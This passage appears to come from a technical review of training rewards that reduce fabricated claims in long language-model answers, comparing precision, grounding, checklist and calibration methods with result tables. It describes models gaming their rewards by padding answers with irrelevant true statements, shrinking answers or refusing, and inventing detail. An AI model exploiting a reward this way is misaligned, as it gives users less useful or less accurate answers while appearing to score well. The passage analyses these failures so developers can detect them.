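| Answer | Precision part | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 claims true | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 60 of 90 claims true | 0.66 | 1.07 | 0.70 |

At λ = 0.1, the answer with thirty false claims scores slightly higher than the answer with one. The order switches at a λ of about 0.09.

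The reward is stricter about single claims than this example suggests. If an answer's precision is P, one more claim raises the expected reward when its chance of being true is above roughly

$$\frac{P^2}{P+\lambda}.$$

For the 90-claim answer, this threshold is about 58% at λ = 0.1 and 66% at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0, it equals the answer's current precision, 67%. Under F1@64, the threshold for the same counts was 39%.

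Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as in their offline work, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 prompts, using four answers to each. The original Llama model judged relevance. The final tests were the same as for the offline models.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
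| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding a small reward for detail to the precision reward (third row) gave the best claim counts, with 8.3 more true claims per answer and only 0.4 more false ones, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. Such statements are unlikely to be false, so including them raises both precision and detail.

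The relevance part largely fixed this. At μ = 0.1, beating the original model's answer adds as much reward as ten points of precision, which is enough to stop padding from raising the total reward when λ is small. With λ = 0.1, the padding returned. The last row has 15.2 more true claims and 6.2 more false ones than the fourth row, so about 71% of the added claims were true, close to the 73% for the claims already there. The extra weight on detail therefore raised the number of false claims by more than half without much reducing the share of claims that were true.

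Chen and colleagues chose the model in the fourth row, trained with no detail reward, as their main model. Its precision is almost the same as their offline DPO model's, but its win rate is much higher than that model's 37.8%. Online training accounts for part of the difference, since the online model trained on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%. Adding relevance to the reward accounts for the larger part, about eleven points.

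### All-or-nothing grounding and checklists

A judge's preference can show that one answer is worse than another, but not what the worse answer is missing. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who had earlier tested Qwen3-4B on short and long questions, replaced general measures of detail with a checklist for each question.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a checklist of required and optional points, and a third model merged the two. The coverage score C is

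$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\times\text{share of required points covered} & \text{if any are missing,}\\0.8+0.2\times\text{share of optional points covered} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

or 0.8 if the answer covers every required point and the checklist has no optional ones. If all fourteen items on the expert's list for Marta Helvig were required, an answer with seven of them would score 0.4, and no number of optional extras would raise that.

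The grounding score G is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. For questions without a document, the judge could rely on general knowledge. The team trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, on 4,000 prompts with five different combinations of these scores.

Each cell in the table gives the Qwen result first and the DeepSeek result second. The first three columns of results are averages over four sets of factual prompts. CL-bench tests whether a model can use new information in its prompt. The last column is a win rate on creative writing. W is again a win against the original model's answer, and F here counts supported sentences.

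| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Claims | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.214 / 0.206 | 0.459 / 0.364 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 0.126 / 0.064 | 0.208 / 0.046 |
| G | 0.412 / 0.512 | 0.334 / 0.163 | 11.7 / 8.6 | 0.090 / 0.017 | 0.108 / 0.016 |
| G + 0.1 ln(1+F) + 0.1W | 0.308 / 0.496 | 0.418 / 0.223 | 19.9 / 8.9 | 0.131 / 0.025 | 0.206 / 0.024 |
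| 0.5G + 0.5C | 0.258 / 0.499 | 0.480 / 0.457 | 23.0 / 17.3 | 0.135 / 0.075 | 0.180 / 0.028 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 0.273 / 0.382 | 0.499 / 0.461 | 24.9 / 17.8 | 0.136 / 0.095 | 0.292 / 0.058 |
| C | 0.097 / 0.149 | 0.546 / 0.528 | 36.0 / 34.5 | 0.159 / 0.092 | 0.376 / 0.056 |

Rewarding only grounding nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully grounded answers but cut its coverage by about a quarter. Under the same reward, the number of claims DeepSeek made fell by more than half. In early runs, its answers shrank within a few training steps, and the team had to add a penalty for very short answers. Rewarding only coverage led Qwen to write 36 claims instead of 16, and fewer than one in ten of its answers were fully grounded.

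The team recommends the mixed reward, 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W, because it was the only one that, for both models, improved on the original in every column except claims. The choice is less obvious for a developer who cares mainly about factual answers, because on DeepSeek 0.5G + 0.5C gave nearly the same coverage as the mixed reward and many more answers that were fully grounded. CL-bench also grades against checklists, so it may favour models trained on them.

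The averages need some care because the separate results for each set of prompts show that about 70% of Qwen's fall in coverage under the grounding reward came from biographies written from memory. Coverage on those fell from about 0.39 to about 0.04, but it fell to roughly the same level with every other reward, including coverage alone, so the grounding reward can't be the specific cause. The original model's score of about 0.39 may also be an error. For DeepSeek, the breakdown appears to swap the rows for G and for G + 0.1 ln(1+F) + 0.1W, which matters little because both rows show low coverage.

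Qwen's results on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document, are cleaner evidence. Rewarding grounding alone cut the average number of claims from 9.5 to 4.6 and coverage from 0.60 to 0.43. The mixed reward raised claims to 15.4 and coverage to 0.75, and still increased the share of fully grounded answers from 44% to 58%.

Part of the grounding reward's effect comes from shorter answers. If errors were independent and claims no more accurate than before, cutting the answers to 4.6 claims would by itself have raised the share of fully grounded answers from 44% to about 67%. The actual share was 81%, so the claims did become more accurate, but more than half of the gain could have come from brevity. By the same calculation, tripling the number of claims under the coverage reward would have lowered the share to about 8%, but it fell only to 25%. The low grounding scores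 under that reward therefore don't show that individual claims became less accurate, although users would still seldom get an answer without an unsupported sentence.

### Why grounding cut claims and precision did not

Rewarding grounding alone led models to say less, while Chen and colleagues' precision-only reward raised true claims from 23.5 to 30.0. Both rewards depend only on whether claims are true, but an additional claim affects them differently. The table shows the average reward for answers in which each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true.

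| Claims in the answer | All-or-nothing reward | F/(T+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

Every added claim lowers the all-or-nothing reward, but graded precision rises if the new claim is more accurate than the rest of the answer. The 1 in the denominator also slightly rewards detail, since an answer with only one claim earns just 0.5 even if the claim is true.

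An all-or-nothing reward also provides no training signal for GRPO where a model is weakest. If all eight biographies of an obscure person contain an error, they all score 0, whether they have one false claim or twenty. This may be why Qwen still wrote almost no fully grounded biographies from memory under any reward.

The results differ partly because the two studies count claims differently. *From Refuse to Richness* reports all claims, true or not. By that measure, Chen and colleagues' precision-only model also made fewer claims, 40.1 per answer instead of 45.6, because it dropped more false claims than it added true ones. The models, prompts and starting points also differed, and Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning stage had already cut true claims to 17.5 before reinforcement learning raised them again.

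A graded reward doesn't guarantee more detail either. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* includes a run that trained a 14B reasoning model with FActScore precision as the factual reward. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, precision rose from 0.532 to 0.647, but the score for supported claims fell from 0.503 to 0.472. On LongFact, the supported-claims score hardly changed. Graded precision seems to leave the amount of detail roughly the same, though it can rise or fall depending on the model and prompts, whereas an all-or-nothing reward steadily pushes answers to be shorter.

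### Training on short and long questions together

In a December 2025 study, Wang and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward on long answers before turning to checklists. They trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B on short factual questions, math problems (some unanswerable), questions about a supplied document, and open-ended questions with no document.

On short questions, a right answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. On long ones, an answer earned 1 only if every claim in it had support, and it lost up to 0.2 for giving too little information and up to 0.2 for bad formatting. The penalty for too little information is too small to offset the incentive in the last table. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, an answer with 5 claims still earns 0.57 on average after the full 0.2 penalty, while an answer with 20 claims and no penalty earns 0.36.

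The published precision and claim counts allow a calculation of true and false claims per answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B in the version where the reward also covered a summary of the model's reasoning:

| Test | True claims | False claims | Wholly right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 47.1% → 79.4% |
| LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 38.0% → 73.0% |
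| Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 5.0% → 44.2% |

On biographies, where most of the original model's claims were false, the training removed about ten false claims per answer and added one true claim. The original model was already fairly accurate on the other two tests, and there the training removed about three true claims for every false one.

Refusals account for much of the last figure in the table. The team found that Qwen declined about 30% of the biography requests, and a refusal counts as fully correct. Wang and colleagues think the model learned caution on short questions and applied it to long ones. That is plausible, but the long-answer reward may also have encouraged refusals, and their main results don't include a model trained only on long questions.

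Two other rewards were meant to restore detail. One was given when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. It did not raise the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge preferred the new, shorter answers anyway. The other was based on the ratio of the number of claims in the new answer to the number in the original, whether or not the claims were true. Answers grew longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

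The team also compared the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one equal to the share of supported claims. Individual claims were slightly more accurate with the graded reward. The team discusses only accuracy in this comparison, so it neither confirms nor rules out the explanation above for shorter answers.

### Checking the whole answer for contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues also give the whole answer a reward of 1 or 0, but their models kept nearly all their true claims. They call their method a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A program retrieves passages from up to ten web pages saved for each prompt, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

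After this training, the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The training therefore removed about 16 false claims and 0.2 correct ones per biography. On AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, answers became shorter and the win rate stayed almost the same.

The table compares this reward with others that the same researchers tried on Qwen3-8B. WildHallucination is a set of questions about people, places and other subjects that users have asked chatbots about.

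| Training | False claims, biographies | False claims, WildHallucination | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO on length-matched pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0% |
| VeriScore as a graded reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Contradiction check | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9% |

The contradiction check and the graded reward were about equally accurate on WildHallucination, so the check's main advantage is in usefulness. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore wrote vaguer, more general answers. They say this baseline follows Chen and colleagues but mention no relevance part, so it is probably closer to the precision-only reward, which also lowered the win rate, than to the version with relevance.

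Two features probably protected the true claims. The first is that the check ignores claims that are unsupported but not contradicted. In Song and colleagues' human check of search results, inconclusive claims far outnumbered contradicted ones, so a judge that required support for every claim would reject many more answers. But if no web page lists Marta Helvig's awards, the check won't catch an invented medal. The training still reduced unsupported claims in biographies, perhaps because a model can't predict which of its doubtful claims a document will contradict, so it learns to leave out most of them.

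The second feature is a penalty for drifting from the original model. The reward never gives credit for a claim, so this penalty is the only part of the objective that preserves detail. In one experiment, a penalty weight of 0.001 was too weak, and the model wrote short, uninformative answers. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. The right weight depends on the model, since the main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without trouble. The researchers also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. Wang and colleagues, whose models lost many true claims, had removed the drift penalty.

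A binary reward doesn't seem to be enough by itself to keep answers useful. When Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward, giving 1 to any answer that scored above 0.5 and 0 to the rest, usefulness still fell. It also fell when they rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, because the model added true but less relevant statements.

Results were more mixed in an independent test. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, reran both the contradiction check and a VeriScore reward with detail and relevance parts, as baselines for their own method. On Llama-3.1-8B, either reward raised the average F1@K over five sets of prompts from 61.5 to about 68. On Qwen3-8B, the average went from 65.6 to 65.2 with VeriScore and 65.8 with the contradiction check, and on Qwen3-4B both rewards lowered it slightly.

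The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement. Removing 16 false claims from a biography while keeping the true ones would raise F1@K considerably for any ordinary K, but Luo and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's biography score rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. They may have tuned these baselines less than the original researchers did. Until someone finds the reason, developers shouldn't assume that the published gains will carry over to another training setup.

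### Checklists from the model's own facts

The checklists in *From Refuse to Richness* come from stronger models, so they may require facts that the model in training hasn't learned, which would encourage guessing. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by building each checklist from what the model can already produce.

Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become the checklist. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small model to score a claim's truthfulness without looking anything up.

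The factual part of the reward is then

$$\kappa\,R_{recall}+\gamma\,R_{precision}+\mu\,R_{truth},$$

with weights that add up to 1. The first term is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. The second is the share it gets right among those it mentions, and the third is the truthfulness model's average score for all claims in the answer. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and excessive length.

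The Baidu team behind the method varied the weights on Qwen2.5-14B. Recall here is the $R_K$ from the F1@K formula, with K = 32.

| Weights κ, γ, μ | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 (checklist only) | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
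| 0, 0, 1 (truthfulness only) | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone nearly halved recall. Rewarding only checklist coverage lowered precision slightly on LongWiki and more on Factory, a set of difficult prompts, where it fell from 0.314 to 0.266. This effect is milder than that of the coverage-only reward in *From Refuse to Richness*, perhaps because the checklist never requires unfamiliar facts and a wrong statement about a checklist item lowers the score. Weighting both rewards together raised precision on LongWiki by twelve points without reducing recall.

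The very high win rates are less impressive than they look because the opponent is a base model with ten examples in its prompt and no training in answering questions. Factory win rates also fell as the weight on truthfulness rose, even where precision improved.

Training the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with this method raised its LongFact precision from 0.788 to 0.808 and its recall at K = 64 from 0.412 to 0.686. These averages imply roughly 26 true and 7 false claims per answer before training, and 44 true and 10 false afterwards. Although precision improved, a typical answer would contain about three more false claims.

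Calculating this reward takes about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 11 for VeriScore on the same system, and requires no searches. Preparation takes about 20 hours. A reward built from the model's own knowledge can't teach it new facts, and errors in the Wikipedia check can end up in the checklist. The truthfulness model also stays fixed while the answers change, so extended training may produce false claims that the truthfulness model scores as true.

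### Signs of a failing reward

The combination of measures that moves during training can show which way a reward is failing.

| Failure | Precision | True claims | False claims | Win rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-answering | Rises | Fall | Fall | Often falls | Truthfulness-only reward on LongWiki |
| Padding with irrelevant truths | Rises | Rise | Little change | Falls | Precision and detail without relevance |
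| Invention for the sake of detail | Falls or stays level | Rise | Rise | May rise | Checklist-only reward on Factory |

Under-answering can start very early in training, as DeepSeek's shrinking answers showed, so a developer should record the number of claims and the share of refusals from the first steps. Detecting padding requires a comparison with the original model's answers, because padding improves every measure based on counting claims. Invented content is easiest to miss when precision holds steady, as it did in Chen and colleagues' run with λ = 0.1.

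The best change to the reward depends on what is going wrong in the answers. If they say too little, a developer can replace an all-or-nothing check with graded precision, strengthen the drift penalty or add a checklist. If they are padded, the developer can add a relevance judge or put less weight on detail. If false claims are rising, the developer can give less credit for coverage or remove checklist points that the model never gets right.

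### Errors in the checker

All these rewards depend on automatic verdicts, and a checker's mistakes can lead a model to under-answer even when all its claims are true. In the earlier example based on Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore, the checker wrongly rejected about 8% of the true claims. If those mistakes were independent, an all-or-nothing reward based on that checker would accept an entirely true answer about 65% of the time if it had 5 claims, but only about 18% of the time if it had 20. Under graded precision, both answers would lose about 8% of their credit for precision. A contradiction check avoids much of this problem because it doesn't penalize claims for missing evidence.

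The choice of checker can also change the result. Wang and colleagues got worse models when Gemini Flash gave the rewards than when GPT-OSS-120B did, which they attribute to GPT-OSS being stricter. In *From Refuse to Richness*, the two final judges gave opposite results for how the grounding reward affected Qwen's coverage in biographies written from a supplied article. Coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.68 when Gemini was the judge, but rose from 0.36 to 0.53 when GPT-OSS was.

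Training and testing with the same checker is riskier still, as with F-DPO. Wang and colleagues' FACTS Grounding results have this weakness, since GPT-OSS-120B both gave the rewards and graded the test. They graded biographies and LongFact with a different model that had web search. Changing the model gives only partial protection. Chen and colleagues' final tests kept the same general procedure, so they would miss errors common to both versions of the checker.

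Cost pushes developers towards cheap checkers. Checking 16,000 answers, four for each of 4,000 prompts, would cost about $1,100 at BAFE's price per answer and over $40,000 at VeriScore's original price. Chen and colleagues ran their own checking models on 32 GPUs instead.

They didn't have people check the final answers, citing the expense, but a small audit is affordable. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, checking 100 answers from before training and 100 from after would cost about $800. The auditors should see claims that the checker accepted as well as those it rejected, because training reinforces the false claims that the checker accepts.

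## Training a model to hedge or leave out what it does not know

Rewards for accuracy can make a model say less about everything. Developers can instead train the model to estimate how reliable each claim is and to change only the doubtful ones.

Suppose a model is writing about Marta Helvig from memory and its best guess for her year of birth is 1921. The guess has a 55% chance of being right, and there is a 90% chance that she was born in the 1920s. The model can handle the date in four ways:

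| Behaviour | Sentence in the biography | Result if she was born in 1923 |
|---|---|---|
| State it as fact | "Helvig was born in Bergen in 1921." | The reader learns a false date |
| Omit it | "Helvig was born in Bergen." | No error, but no sign that a date is missing |
| Make it less specific | "Helvig was born in Bergen in the 1920s." | The claim is true but less precise |
| Mark it as uncertain | "Helvig was born in Bergen, possibly in 1921." | The guess is wrong, but the reader has a warning |

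Whether a model should guess the exact date or give only the decade depends on the reader. A historian who plans to check the archives may want the guess, while someone copying the date into a textbook is better off with the decade. A guess marked as a guess is not a fabrication, because the model doesn't state it as fact. Any hedging therefore lowers the number of fabrications, whether or not the model had reason to doubt the claim.

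### Calibration-aware generation

Luo and colleagues, whose tests of two reinforcement-learning rewards gave mixed results, ran those tests as a comparison for their own method, calibration-aware generation. It works on models that write out their reasoning before they answer:

1. The model reasons about and answers 5,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for explanations from Reddit.
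2. VeriScore checks the claims in each sentence of the reasoning. The sentence gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold and "unreliable" if it doesn't. A third label covers sentences with nothing to check.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer. It keeps what rests on reliable sentences, softens or removes what rests on unreliable ones, and adds nothing new.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on its own reasoning r, the labels c and the rewritten answer $\tilde y$.

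For a question x, the training minimises

$$-\log \pi(r,c\mid x)-\log \pi(\tilde y\mid x,r,c).$$

The first term teaches the model to predict which of its statements a fact check would support, and the second teaches it to write an answer that follows those predictions. After training, the model produces the labels itself, without search. Smaller models then get further training, in which a larger trained model corrects them word by word.

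When Luo and colleagues switched "unreliable" labels to "reliable", answers grew longer, and the opposite switch shortened them. On Qwen3-14B, the full method raised the average F1@K from 67.5 to 73.1. Training on only the rewritten answers gave 69.7, and training on the labels with the original answers gave 68.0.

The table compares the method with the two reinforcement-learning rewards, using results averaged over five sets of prompts. Recall is the $R_K$ part of F1@K. Each cell gives the result for Qwen3-8B first, then Llama-3.1-8B.

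| Training | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% / 62.9% | 79.4% / 67.7% | 65.6 / 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3% / 63.0% | 78.0% / 80.6% | 65.2 / 68.0 |
| Contradiction check | 62.7% / 62.6% | 76.2% / 81.0% | 65.8 / 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8% / 70.4% | 73.1% / 79.0% | 69.1 / 71.8 |
| The same, with correction by a larger model | 69.7% / – | 76.8% / – | 70.6 / – |

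Only calibration-aware generation raised precision substantially. In biographies written by Qwen3-8B, it raised precision from 30.7% to 45.6% but lowered recall from 65.2% to 57.9%. These averages imply that the biographies contained roughly half as many false claims and about a tenth fewer true ones.

The loss of true claims may be larger than the drop in recall, because recall counts true claims only up to K. If K is 30, an answer cut from 60 true claims to 30 loses no recall. Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter, yet its recall fell by only one point. Luo and colleagues don't report the number of true claims, or how often the model softened a doubtful claim instead of omitting it.

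VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore and found that about a third of the claims it rejected were true, so training on its labels probably teaches a model to distrust some obscure facts it knows.

The threshold in step 2 reflects how much harm a false claim does, following the same rule as Kalai and colleagues' confidence threshold for single questions. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best scores in Luo and colleagues' tests. At 0.4, the penalty for a false claim is two-thirds of the reward for a true one. This is lenient, but so is F1@K, which at a score of 72 rewards any claim with more than a 36% chance of being true. A developer who considers false claims more harmful than this penalty implies should set a higher threshold.

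### Marking doubtful claims

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to flag gaps in their knowledge for the reader, which calibration-aware generation doesn't require. They checked a model's answers claim by claim and rewrote some of the false claims as admissions of uncertainty, such as "I am not sure when Helvig was born". They first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on these rewritten answers. They then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewritten answer to the original, and the original to a third version that hedged true claims and left the false ones unchanged.

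These are the results per answer for Mistral-7B. The last column is the share of hedges about a specific fact where the model got that fact wrong when asked for it directly.

| Prompts | True claims | False claims | Hedged claims after training | Hedges that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 80.7% |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 54.6% |
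| WildHallucination | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 61.8% |

In biographies, the model made 21 fewer false claims but hedged only 6 claims, so most of the improvement came from saying less. It left out one true claim for every four false ones. On LongFact, where the model was already accurate, it left out nearly three true claims for every false one, and almost half its hedges were unjustified by this measure. Some of those hedges may still have prevented errors, because models often state a fact correctly when asked about it alone but get it wrong in a long answer.

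A model can also hedge by stating how likely a claim is. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model well calibrated if its answers let readers make well-calibrated forecasts. Answers to which readers give a 60% chance, for example, should be right 60% of the time. The researchers sampled many paragraphs from Llama 2 7B on each topic and had another model summarise them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 11 of 20 samples gave 1921 as Helvig's year of birth, the summary might give that year a 55% chance.

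After fine-tuning on the summaries, they used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader. The reader answers a related question from the text, and the reward is log q, where q is the probability the reader gives to the correct answer. Suppose a claim has probability p of being true and the text leads the reader to believe it with probability s. The average reward is then

$$p\log s+(1-p)\log(1-s),$$

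which is highest when s equals p. For a claim that is 95% likely to be true, an honest statement earns −0.20 on average and "it could go either way" earns −0.69, so hedging everything doesn't pay. Bluffing is worse. Claiming 99% confidence in something only 60% likely earns −1.85, compared with −0.67 for an honest 60%.

Band and colleagues found in both human and automated evaluations that their model was much better calibrated than versions trained for factuality, and similarly accurate. The result comes from an old, small model.

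Later methods change how the model hedges. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to fine-tune a model to add a phrase that matches its estimated confidence without changing what it asserts. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to put a confidence number after each sentence.

### Meeting a chosen error rate

None of this training guarantees a particular error rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method that does, by removing claims after the model has written its answer.

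The developer collects answers to n prompts, gives every claim a confidence score and has someone check the claims. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims. To allow an error rate of α, the developer sorts these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. With 99 answers and α = 10%, that is the 90th lowest. The developer then removes the claims that score below this cut-off from every new answer.

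If the new prompt comes from the same source as the others, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. It therefore has a 90-in-100 chance of being no higher than the chosen one. In general,

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is supported})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

With GPT-4, the method raised the share of fully supported biographies from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims.

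The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, although the method then has to remove more claims. It has several limits:

- It is an average over prompts. A model could be right on all of the easiest three-quarters and on only 60% of the rest and still meet a 90% target.
- An empty answer counts as correct.
- The new prompts and the checked ones must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that different phrasing or a change of model can break this assumption, so a developer should repeat the calibration after any further training.
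- It treats an answer as factual if each claim is, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out. Removing one step of an argument can leave later steps without support.

The target is also all-or-nothing, which makes it hard to meet in long answers. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) instead aims for a chosen average share of false claims, and makes doubtful claims more general before resorting to removing them. The model scores its confidence in each claim. If a claim scores below a threshold, the model writes vaguer versions, such as "1921", "the early 1920s" and "the twentieth century", and keeps the most specific one that passes. A set of checked prompts determines the threshold. In tests, the actual error rate was usually close to the target.

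To compare this with removal, they needed to measure how much information a vague claim retains. If $N$ is the number of people in a database and $N_c$ the number who fit the claim, its information is

$$1-\frac{\log N_c}{\log N}.$$

"Born in London" has an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information. Making claims vaguer instead of removing them lowered GPT-5.2's error rate in biographies by 36%, averaged over different amounts of retained information. The mean improvement over five models was 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact.

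Simply instructing a model to be only as specific as its confidence allowed led to more errors at the same level of information, with an error rate about 12 points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact. The full procedure needs several extra steps for every answer, but *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) shows that developers can fine-tune a model to adjust how specific its claims are.

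### Measuring whether hedges are in the right place

These methods can fail when the model hedges nearly everything, hedges the wrong claims, or sounds certain when the confidence estimate is poor. To see which measures reveal each problem, suppose a biography should cover 20 facts and the model knows 12 of them. It gets those 12 right and gets the other 8 wrong unless it hedges them.

| Model | Precision of unhedged claims | Known facts stated correctly | Unknown facts marked uncertain | Hedges that fall on unknown facts |
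|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 60% | 100% | 0% | – |
| Hedges all but two known facts | 100% | 17% | 100% | 44% |
| Hedges half of each kind | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Hedges seven unknown facts and one known | 92% | 92% | 88% | 88% |

The second model would rank best on precision alone, although it is nearly useless. The third model sounds careful, but its unhedged claims are no more accurate than those of a model that never hedges.

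The last three measures come from *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that specifies which facts an answer must cover. It counts a fact as known if the model gets it right at least once in five attempts. The researchers instructed ten models, now outdated, to express uncertainty. In long answers, none did so for more than 6% of the facts it didn't know. GPT-4 had the highest rate, but only 14% of its hedges were about facts it didn't know.

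More recent evidence suggests that unprompted hedges are still a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge.

If a model states numerical confidence, the evaluator should group claims by the stated number and check what share of each group is true. Luo and colleagues instead report AUC, which measures whether reliable statements tend to get higher estimates than unreliable ones. A model whose estimates were all 20 points too high could still have a perfect AUC. If confidence is estimated by repeated sampling, a model that gives the same wrong date every time will appear certain of it.

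Vagueness has to be measured separately, because "born in the twentieth century" counts as one supported claim, just as an exact date does. A model can therefore become vaguer without lowering its precision or detail level. Goren and colleagues' information score would detect this.

### How readers and judges respond

Readers seem to accept moderate hedging. In Yang and colleagues' human evaluation of LoGU, answers from a model trained with a target of 20% hedged claims were the most helpful, followed by the original answers, while a target of 60% made answers less helpful and less fluent. People and model judges also generally preferred Goren and colleagues' less specific answers to the originals.

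Ordinary preference data slightly favors text without hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. The difference may arise because hedged answers are more often wrong, rather than from a dislike of hedging itself. A hedge helps readers only if it marks the claims that are uncertain. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made users accept fewer answers without improving the users' accuracy.

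Automated judges react much more strongly to hedging. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a Llama 3 judge favoured GPT-4o over the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers without otherwise changing the content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

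By contrast, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and model judges prefer broad, unspecific claims more than people do. Ordinary preference training after any of these methods might therefore remove the warnings and make the remaining claims vaguer, although no published study appears to have tested this.

A developer can first test the reward model by making two copies of each fact-checked answer, one that marks a false claim as uncertain and one that marks a true claim as uncertain. A good reward model should score the first copy above the original and the second below it. If it scores both below the original, it is penalising hedging itself. The correction tested in *One Bias After Another* made reward models score direct answers higher where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and uncertain answers higher where they had not.

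## Reducing invention in image descriptions

When a model describes a photograph, the evidence is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember anything and fabrication is easier to check. Anyone can see whether a photograph of Marta Helvig's study contains a lamp, but it may be impossible to prove that she never won a medal. Researchers who study image descriptions, or captions, therefore often count the objects that a model mentions but the image lacks.

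Models still invent objects, partly because they don't recognise everything in an image and partly because they base each word on the text they have already written as well as on the image. A model that has just described a stove and a sink is likely to mention a refrigerator next, whether or not the photograph shows one. As a caption grows, the model has more of its own text to build on and fewer real objects left to add.

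### Checking captions against objects

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the objects in a caption with a list of what the image contains. Its two versions measure the share of object mentions that are invented and the share of captions with at least one invented object.

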